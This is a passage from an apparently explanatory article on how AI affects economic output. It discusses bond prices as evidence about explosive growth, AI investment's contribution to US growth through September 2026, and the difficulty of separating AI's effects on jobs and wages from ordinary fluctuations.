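The market could be mistaken. Someone convinced that growth will explode could borrow for thirty years at today's rates and would profit as soon as other investors came to agree, even before growth sped up. Too few people have done this to move prices much. But most bondholders have probably never thought carefully about machines that build machines, so bond prices should count for less as evidence on this question than on next year's inflation.

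### AI's effect on output so far

So far, AI has affected American output most clearly through companies' spending on it. EconoTimes cites a Business Today report that AI-related investment contributed 1.39 percentage points to growth over the four quarters to September 2026. That is a large share of growth in an economy that normally expands by 2 or 3% a year, but much of the equipment is imported and so does not add to American output.

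Effects beyond this spending are harder to see. Karger and colleagues review studies of employment and wages and conclude that AI may already be affecting some groups of workers, but that its effect on the whole economy is hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations.

Companies' spending on AI raises output much as any investment boom would. Machine labour would instead show up as output growing much faster than the number of people at work. It would have to appear in construction, metals and machinery before factories could multiply at the speeds Binder calculates.
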